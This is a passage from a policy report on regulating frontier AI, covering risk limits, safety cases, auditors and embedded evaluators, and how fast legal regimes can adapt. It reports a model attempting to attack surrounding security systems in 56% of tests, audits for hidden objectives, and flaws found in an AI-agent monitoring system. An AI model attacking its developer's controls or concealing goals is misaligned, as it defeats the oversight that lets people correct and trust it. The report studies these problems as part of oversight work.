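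Nuclear engineers can't rely on accident records in the same way, because serious accidents are rare. They trace the sequences of failures that could lead to a release of radiation and combine the probabilities of the individual failures, many of which they know from experience with pumps, valves and power supplies. Under a target set by Britain's nuclear regulator, the yearly probability of an accident at a site that would kill 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

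British law also requires companies to keep reducing risk after they have met such a limit. The rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal miner who died when part of a mine roadway collapsed. Under it, a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The rule sets no fixed ratio, but at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1980s, the regulator suggested that a measure could cost about twice its benefit where the risk to the public was low, and up to 10 times where it was high.

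Frontier AI has no accident records like aviation's or failure rates like nuclear power's. Developers can still use limits on risk, but they would have to guess some of the numbers needed to estimate it.

### A worked estimate for the invented model

Suppose the developer estimates the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack over one year by multiplying the number of misuse attempts by a series of probabilities. The probabilities in this example are all assumptions.

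| Step | Assumption | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| People try to misuse the model for hacking | 5,000 attempts | 5,000 |
| An attempt gets past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| The person belongs to a group able and willing to attack critical systems | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| The model completes the attack on a real network | 1 in 10 | 0.05 |
| The developer's staff fail to stop it in time | 1 in 5 | 0.01 |
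| The attack causes more than $1 billion in damage | 1 in 20 | 0.0005 |

The model completed 3 of 10 simulated attacks, but the table is based on the assumption that real networks are three times as hard to attack. The resulting probability is about 1 in 2,000 a year.

If such an attack would cause $2 billion in damage on average, the expected harm is 0.0005 × $2 billion, or $1 million a year. That looks negligible for a company with $2 billion in revenue, but the model's risk would be five times the limit if the regulator set it at 1 in 10,000 a year. Expected harm averages a rare disaster over many years without one, and people may reasonably refuse a risk of disaster even when the average is small. The total risk also grows with the number of developers. If twenty companies each had this risk, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 in 100 every year.

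The estimate can also help determine whether another safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a night shift of human monitors would halve the chance that staff miss an attack, reducing the expected harm by $500,000 a year. If the shift cost $3 million, or six times its benefit, the developer could leave it out under the Sizewell factors if the risk were low, but not if it were high.

But nobody knows whether the assumptions are right. If all five probabilities were wrong by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the answer could be as low as about 1 in 490,000 or as high as about 1 in 8. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a likely range of about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 170. Even that range includes the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the calculation can't determine whether the developer may release the model.

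### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but for now rely primarily on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They consider risk thresholds more principled because they directly define how much risk is too much, but nobody can estimate the risk reliably. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part.

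In the invented case, the developer has to cut the risk to a fifth, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. If everything else stayed the same, the model could complete at most 1 in 50 attacks on real networks, or about 6 in 100 simulated ones. That gives the developer a reasoned capability threshold to replace the 2 in 10 it had picked. Ten runs are too few to test for the new threshold, because a model with exactly the permitted success rate would fail all ten more than half the time, and many models somewhat above that rate would also fail all ten. Alternatively, the developer could accept the model's abilities and improve the safeguards until only 1 in 500 misuse attempts gets through.

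Researchers have begun to replace invented estimates with real ones. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks and divided each attack into steps. Human experts, and language models standing in for them, estimated how a given score on hacking benchmarks would affect the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage. A simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty. The link from a benchmark score to an attacker's success is the weak point, because it still rests on opinion.

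For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed specialists about biological risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. Even if each such epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

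This is close to what Koessler and colleagues want, since it links a specific test result to a change in risk, and that change to the safeguards that would reverse it. But the figures are forecasts about an event that experts have hardly any data on. Most participants also expected the test result to be years away when a model had already achieved it, so their forecasts of its consequences may be no more accurate.

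Developers still mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight numbered claims that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and is unknown to the company, and another is that the resulting harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A regulator with a 1% limit would need to know which numbers these phrases stand for, because the remaining risk is 0.4% if they mean 1% and 60%, but more than 2% if they mean 5% and 55%.

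In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Readers can see from these verbal ratings that the estimate rose, but without a number they can't tell whether the risk had doubled or grown tenfold, or how much further it could rise before the company would stop.

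### A low score as a simple safety case

A developer whose model scores far below a threshold can avoid most of these calculations, because the low score can support a short safety case based on inability. The developer doesn't have to show that its filters work or that the model is disposed to behave well. If the invented model had failed every one of several hundred simulated attacks, most of the evidence missing from its claim tree would no longer be needed.

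Anthropic argues this way about CB-2, claiming that Opus 5.5 has weaknesses that prevent it from replacing a specialist. It can't argue this for CB-1 and has to rely on safeguards, so the same model needs a simple case for CB-2 and a difficult one for CB-1. Anthropic expects a similar progression for sabotage by its own systems. While the risk is only plausible, the case can rest heavily on what the models can't do. Later it will need some mix of restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

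OpenAI can no longer rely on the simple safety case for Astra's hacking abilities, so it has to show both that customers can't misuse the model and that the model won't attack anything on its own initiative. To test the second claim, it reused the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems rather than solve the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

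That result is encouraging, but a failed attempt would have been stronger evidence. A model that didn't try to break into a system may try under other conditions, particularly if it recognised the test, whereas a model that can't break in will fail there too. A model much better at hacking than Astra would be rated Critical too, because OpenAI's framework has no higher level, and the company would have to decide how much stronger the safeguards should be without another threshold to guide it.

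## Independent auditors, verification bodies and embedded evaluators

When a company sets its own thresholds and interprets its own tests, the public has to take its word unless someone independent can check its claims. An auditor can check whether the company followed its own framework. An outside reviewer can go further and judge whether the company's models are as safe as it claims. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access similar to an employee's, and can ask about things that aren't in any report.

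Outside risk reviews have been running for about a year, and embedded evaluators started work in October 2026. Compliance audits are the only one of the three that an American state requires, and they don't begin until 2028.

### Auditing a company against its own framework

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It is the first such requirement. Advocates had wanted the same rule in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

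The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes or copies. The company chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the audit provisions don't stop the company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

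The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Under the audit provisions, the state's Attorney General is also entitled only to a redacted copy. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

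The invented model is too small for the Illinois law to cover. If it were covered, the auditor could report that the developer had complied with its own framework, because the 300 failed misuse attempts satisfied the framework's release rule. The auditor could do this without asking whether the rule's limit of 1 in 100 was sensible or whether the attackers were skilled. The audit could still reveal that the developer never made the 300 attempts, or that it made 320 and left out the 20 that succeeded.

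### An outside opinion on the risk

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. It published the first review in October 2025 and four more by early November 2026. One review covered the risk that Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. For that review, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

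METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one and explained how they differed, so readers can check whether talking to Anthropic softened METR's opinion. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed, so an outside reviewer can improve a company's argument as well as grade it.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Even with funding that doesn't come from developers, METR still needs their permission to do its evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute was in the same position when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the institute having tested it.

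Anthropic's June 2026 framework would make this kind of review compulsory. Within six months of the law's enactment, every covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and be able to question the company. It would then publish its view of the company's reasoning, including whether it disagreed about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it wanted.

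The evaluator's opinion could also have legal force. Under one option in the framework, a government agency could stop a developer from releasing further models if the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. A related option would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment. This would protect developers from a hostile official, but a lenient evaluator could leave the agency with no grounds to act. The framework is a proposal, and the later AEGIS draft would leave the decision to a judge.

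### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who works from a company's report can miss whatever the company left out. To address this, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

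Anthropic's first embedded evaluators came from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

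Most of Anthropic's evaluators will have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier will carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developer's control. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside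 models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These assessors get a good deal of access, though much less than an employee has. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI will share materials including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems when an assessment needs them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complains that nobody gets access to Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to each other. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company hasn't approved.

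Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or practicality, but it has agreed not to withhold data just because it would look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

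Mowshowitz objects on thezvi that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main job in Amodei's plan. METR had asked to examine internal incidents and proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour than OpenAI agreed to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also see the pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside assessors were still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised.

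OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It has told reporters that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect releases. The objection is to calling the current access employee-like, not to running a pilot, which is a reasonable way to find out what works. No law required OpenAI to offer a four-month assessment by Apollo.

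| | Illinois audit | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework and the law? | Is the company managing its risks and keeping its commitments? | Do models try to undermine their developer's control, and would anyone notice? |
| Access | Material the auditor reasonably needs | Roughly that of internal risk assessors | Agreed models, data and employees |
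| Publication | By the company, with redactions | By METR, with redactions it can dispute | By Apollo, with limits on evidence it can explain |
| Status | Begins in 2028 | Began in October 2026 | Four-month pilot announced in November 2026 |

Short visits have already found problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee also spent three weeks. It is hard to say how much they missed. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that even six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with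 rotating staff and decades of practice.

Giving evaluators access creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with deep access to several developers would be a more attractive target, because an attacker could learn about all of them from one break-in.

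### The case for auditors with secret information

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy research head Miles Brundage and colleagues, makes the fullest case for outside scrutiny. It argues that publishing more documents can't provide this scrutiny, because developers have good reasons to keep some details secret and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. An expert auditor with secure access can examine those details and publish a conclusion without revealing them. Investors, who never see a company's bank records, rely on financial auditors in much the same way.

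Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to help the industry. A hospital that can't tell whether a model is trustworthy may refuse to use it even where it would save lives, while a less careful customer may use it where it shouldn't.

Four proposed AI Assurance Levels would show readers how much an auditor's approval is worth. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system over a limited period. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Auditors who rely on documents the company selected can catch mistakes but not a determined lie. The highest level is not yet achievable because nobody can verify everything a developer does with its computers.

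### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Developers that aren't required to accept outside examiners need a reason to invite them. Ball proposes protection from some lawsuits. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and developers could choose whether to take part. People harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer for negligence or similar wrongs. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

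Ball wants several private bodies to compete, with different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. If one found a cheaper or more reliable method, developers could move to it without waiting for a legislature. He also thinks such a body could pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. Because the system is voluntary, it has to offer developers something better than the existing law.

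Certifiers might compete by being lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, such as government oversight of the certifiers, but a government would need to know a good deal about AI safety to recognise a bad certificate. The bargain itself is also a problem. Protection from lawsuits will attract few developers unless courts often hold them responsible for what customers do, and in that case victims would lose valuable claims. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, says that compliance with a federal regime shouldn't itself give a company immunity or even a presumption in its favour.

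California considered a version of Ball's idea in SB 813. Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405, another 2025 bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors, rules against conflicts of interest and a way to report auditors for misconduct. California's new laws on AI auditors do not require anyone to hire one, so their effect will depend on whether customers, investors or other laws create demand for audits.

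The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would combine licensed private verifiers with a power to suspend models. Private verifiers alone can withhold approval but can't take a dangerous model off the market. The suspension power would address that weakness, but it would also give a verifier's mistakes more serious consequences.

### Insurers as examiners

Unlike an auditor, an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it has a reason to look for dangers that a developer has missed. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured because explosions cost it money. An AI insurer could likewise demand an audit before selling a policy and charge developers less if they have better safeguards.

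This works well for losses that are frequent enough to measure and small enough to pay, but a catastrophe caused by AI would be neither. Suppose an insurer offered the invented developer $500 million of cover against the cyberattack in the earlier estimate. If the attack's yearly probability is between 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 170, the expected payout is between about $22,000 and $2.9 million a year. Pooling policies wouldn't help much, because one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

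An insurance policy also limits how much the insurer pays out, so an insurer, like a company that can go bankrupt, would lose no more in an enormous disaster than in a large one. It would want safeguards that make any disaster less likely, but would have no financial reason to pay for an inspection that only helped keep a large disaster from becoming enormous.

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about anything above that. Because they share this cost, each operator has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. Frontier developers could set up a similar pool, but there are far fewer developers than reactors, and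 the state would probably still bear the cost of the worst disasters.

### What happened in Gujarat when auditors stopped working for the plants

There is good evidence from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat that the way auditors are hired and paid affects what they report. Certain industrial plants there had to be audited every year by a private firm, which the plants chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

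The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Other engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The true figure was 59%, according to the repeat measurements. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, as they would if auditors were making up numbers to suit their clients. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the reduction came from the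 worst polluters.

Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so incompetence can't explain the old results. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements were all introduced together. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement.

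### Random assignment with very few evaluators

Anthropic's framework proposes something similar for AI. It warns that companies may seek out the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could cover the cost. In Illinois, however, developers will choose their own auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose all of theirs in the current pilots.

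Gujarat's repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. An engineer can take a second reading from a chimney, but there is no equivalent measurement of whether a model would deceive its developer. Hiding a known fault in a model and seeing which evaluators find it would be a better check than Anthropic's suggestion of rating evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning, which wouldn't necessarily show whether they were right. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test with four teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three teams found the model's hidden objective. The fourth, which had only the access an ordinary customer would have, failed. Regulators could use such exercises to test evaluators and to find out how much access an evaluator needs.

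The other difficulty is finding enough evaluators. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. Random assignment would help little if only three organisations were competent, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators also need months to learn how a company's systems work, so frequent reassignment would waste much of what they had learned.

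Finding evaluators is probably a bigger obstacle than paying for them. Hosting six evaluators at each of the twelve companies with safety frameworks would cost $36 million a year, at $500,000 a person. The 72 people would be much harder to find, since AI companies are trying to hire the same specialists. But a shortage of people doesn't explain the narrow terms of OpenAI's pilots, because METR was available and had asked to do more.

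Illinois has given the industry until 2028 to train auditors. A firm qualifies under the state's law if it employs or contracts with experts in frontier AI safety, so large accounting and consulting firms could enter the market by hiring a few. Anthropic is already working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Accenture also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models, and the Illinois law doesn't define the "financial interest" that would disqualify an auditor.

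## Which regimes can keep up with the technology

When Illinois's first mandatory audits begin in 2028, auditors will probably examine models that no one has started training yet. A requirement written today will suit those models only if it is broad enough to cover them or can be changed in time. Supporters of safety cases say developers can use new methods in their next case without waiting for a new law. Others reply that officials can update rules too, and that it is easier for a firm to follow a rule than to guess what a reviewer will accept.

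### When a rule is worth writing

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyses the costs of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He calls a law a "rule" if its content is settled before anyone acts, and a "standard" if a court or an official settles its content afterwards, when applying it to what someone did. A duty to take reasonable care is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write because the authority has to work out the answer in advance. Standards usually cost more to apply because each firm, and then an official, has to work out what the standard requires.

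A rule is therefore cheaper overall if enough similar decisions follow before it goes out of date:

N > (R − S) / (s − r)

N is the number of decisions during the rule's useful life. R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s are the costs of applying each to one decision.

Suppose a rule requiring a detailed test of hacking ability costs $6 million to write into law, while a standard imposing a broad duty to keep the risk acceptable costs $1 million. For each model, applying the test costs $100,000, and writing and reviewing an argument under the standard costs $600,000. The rule is cheaper after more than 10 decisions, since $5 million divided by $500,000 is 10. If five developers each release one model a year and the test lasts a year, there are five decisions, so the rule costs $6.5 million and the standard costs $4 million. If each developer releases four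 models a year, there are 20 decisions, so the rule costs $8 million and the standard costs $13 million.

The number of releases therefore matters as much as the number of developers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. But frequent releases make a standard easier to apply, because a developer can reuse much of its previous argument, as Anthropic did when it compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1.

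These sums leave out the cost of a wrong decision, which could easily be larger than all the other costs. If an outdated test raised the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, it would add $10 million in expected harm. A standard would also add expected harm if developers could persuade a weak reviewer to accept bad arguments.

Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. This favours rules over standards that courts interpret only after the event. A safety case that a regulator reviews before release is a partial exception, because the developer learns what is required before it sells the model, though only after paying to train it.

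### How long laws take and how long tests last

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, but the Council and the European Parliament added one during negotiations, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

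The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems are taking longer. These duties cover uses such as hiring, credit and education rather than catastrophic risk from frontier models, but they show how long it can take to put a detailed law into practice. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, and AI built into products such as lifts and toys has until August 2028.

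| | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fines for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU amendment delaying those duties | Proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
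| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Launch, July 2025 | Saturation, September 2026 | 14 months |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If a law had named the July 2025 version, developers would have had to keep running a faulty test until someone amended the law.

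Scores rose even faster on GPQA, an earlier benchmark of graduate-level science questions. When researchers published the benchmark in November 2023, GPT-4 answered 39% of the questions correctly. Ten months later, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored human experts on a selection of the questions.

Neither benchmark measures danger, but tests of dangerous abilities can stop being useful in the same way, as ExploitBench did with Astra. The 16-month delay to the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems is by itself longer than Tier 4 stayed useful.

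A saturated test can still be useful to a regulator. If a law requires safeguards for every model that passes a hacking test, and all new models pass it, then all new models must have the safeguards. The law may cover some harmless models, but it doesn't exempt dangerous ones. An outdated compute threshold can fail more dangerously, by exempting smaller models with dangerous abilities.

SB 53 also shows that a legislature can pass a law in less time than AI models take to saturate a hard benchmark. The bill passed quickly partly because California left the thresholds and tests to each company's framework. A bill that specified them would probably have taken longer to pass and gone out of date sooner.

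### Why the European duties were late

Many of the high-risk duties are broad, so the European delay is hard to blame on rigid rules. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and leaves technical standards to explain how to achieve it. According to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had become harder than expected partly because those standards were late and national authorities had been slow to set up their arrangements for supervising and checking systems.

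The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*, the German IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich is quoted as considering the original deadline practically impossible to meet.

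This supports the main objection to flexible duties, that firms can't prepare for a requirement until someone tells them what it means. A safety-case regime would have the same problem if a government enacted it before reviewers had decided what counts as a good argument. The June 2026 release restrictions were worse for developers because officials had published no criteria.

The other objection is that someone under pressure can loosen a flexible standard, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. But the EU also delayed rules whose dates were fixed in law. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied Brussels to ease the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, denied that the EU was backing down and said it wanted the standards and guidelines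 ready first. Anthropic could decide alone, whereas the EU needed eight months and the agreement of its legislators.

Postponing a requirement also doesn't fix any problems with it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly gave Brussels more time. The amendment did make one substantive addition, a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the wider package, so legislators can tighten a law fairly quickly when they agree on the harm.

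### Updating a rule without a new law

Legislators can plan for change by requiring regular reviews. California requires a yearly review of its frontier-model definition, with the first recommendation due by 1 January 2027. A yearly review would be frequent enough for most of the changes described here, but the legislature still has to pass a bill to change the definition. If that takes another year, a problem that appears just after one review could remain in the law for about two years.

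Delegated powers remove that step. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The Commission's power to make these amendments lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it, according to the provision reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XI*.

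So the Commission could change the threshold in much less time than a benchmark like Tier 4 lasts. But it would have to decide whether to lower it because algorithms are becoming more efficient or, if the aim is to cover only the frontier, raise it because the largest training runs are growing. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even regular updates by experts can't keep the threshold effective if a growing share of progress comes from methods that use little training compute.

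Some thresholds adjust automatically. Legislators amended SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, to add a requirement that a covered model cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. If the price of computing power halved, a developer could use twice as much before reaching that amount, without anyone changing the law. This would keep ordinary models exempt as computing gets cheaper. But a developer with a better algorithm could build a dangerous model for less than $100 million, so the amount of computing that is exempt could rise when it needed to fall.

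Technical standards are supposed to let experts change the details without changing the law. The European process has been slow so far, taking almost three and a half years from the request to the first standard. For general-purpose models, the Commission still hadn't requested standards by October 2026. It relied instead on the Code of Practice, which experts had drafted in about nine months. But following the Code doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

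An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law they might otherwise leave alone. For example, a mandatory waiting period for new models could lapse after two years unless Congress renewed it. But a useful law may also lapse because legislators are busy or deadlocked. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects American companies that share information about cyber threats, expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress didn't revive it until November. An expiry date therefore suits a temporary restriction better than a duty to report incidents, which should remain useful however the models change.

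### Whether safety cases are fast in practice

A safety case can change as soon as the developer has a better method, but the developer may still have to wait for the reviewer. Britain's nuclear regulator took about five years, from January 2017 to February 2022, to assess the design of the UK HPR1000 reactor. That may be reasonable for a plant that should run for sixty years, but a frontier model would be obsolete long before such a review ended.

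AI reviews could be much shorter, especially if each focused on changes since the previous model. OpenAI says it now uses safety cases internally, and it couldn't release models at its current rate if every case took years. But its reviewers work for the company and already know its systems. No government has yet reviewed a full safety case for a frontier model under a deadline, so the claim that safety cases can keep up with the technology is still partly a prediction.

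A country with no specific AI law has flexibility too, but it isn't necessarily keeping up with the technology. Britain relies on existing regulators and voluntary testing. Officials can change voluntary arrangements quickly, but they can't make developers accept the changes. Mondaq reported in September 2026 that the government had been hinting at an AI bill for some time without publishing a consultation, and that a parliamentary committee had called the existing legal framework "patchy and confused".

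### The order on flexibility

Judged only by how quickly its requirements can change, the regimes come out roughly as follows.

| Rank | Regime | What has to happen before the requirement changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company frameworks with disclosure | The company rewrites its framework and publishes the reasons |
| 2 | Safety cases under a broad legal duty | The developer writes a new argument and a reviewer accepts it |
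| 3 | Independent examination | The examiner changes its questions, if its access and terms allow |
| 4 | Capability thresholds in law | An agency replaces the tests, while the description of the danger stays the same |
| 5 | Licensing | The authority revises its criteria and applicants learn what they are |
| 6 | Compute thresholds | An agency or legislature changes the number, which may still be a poor proxy |
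| 7 | Detailed prescriptive rules | The legislature amends the law |

Company frameworks are the easiest to adapt because a company can change its own without anyone's permission, which is also their main weakness. Safety cases are the most flexible of the regimes that could bind a developer to an outcome it didn't choose. Independent examination is hard to rank because an embedded evaluator can follow a new problem the day it appears, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks the company's own framework. Licensing would be as flexible as safety cases if a licence depended on a safety case and the authority reviewed it quickly.

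Rules about tests and safety methods rank last at keeping up with the technology. Under Kaplow's formula, it is better to write rules on incident deadlines and off switches now, because they cost little to apply and the same wording can cover hundreds of decisions.

Most of this ranking depends on how institutions are likely to behave, since few of them have had to update anything yet. Compute thresholds would rank higher if the Commission changed its figure within a few months of good evidence, and did so more than once. Prescriptive rules would rank higher if California's legislature regularly acted on the yearly recommendations, or if standards bodies began to replace outdated tests within a year. Safety cases would rank lower if government reviews took longer than the gap between major models, or if developers kept submitting nearly the same argument even as their models changed.

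## Which regimes resist capture

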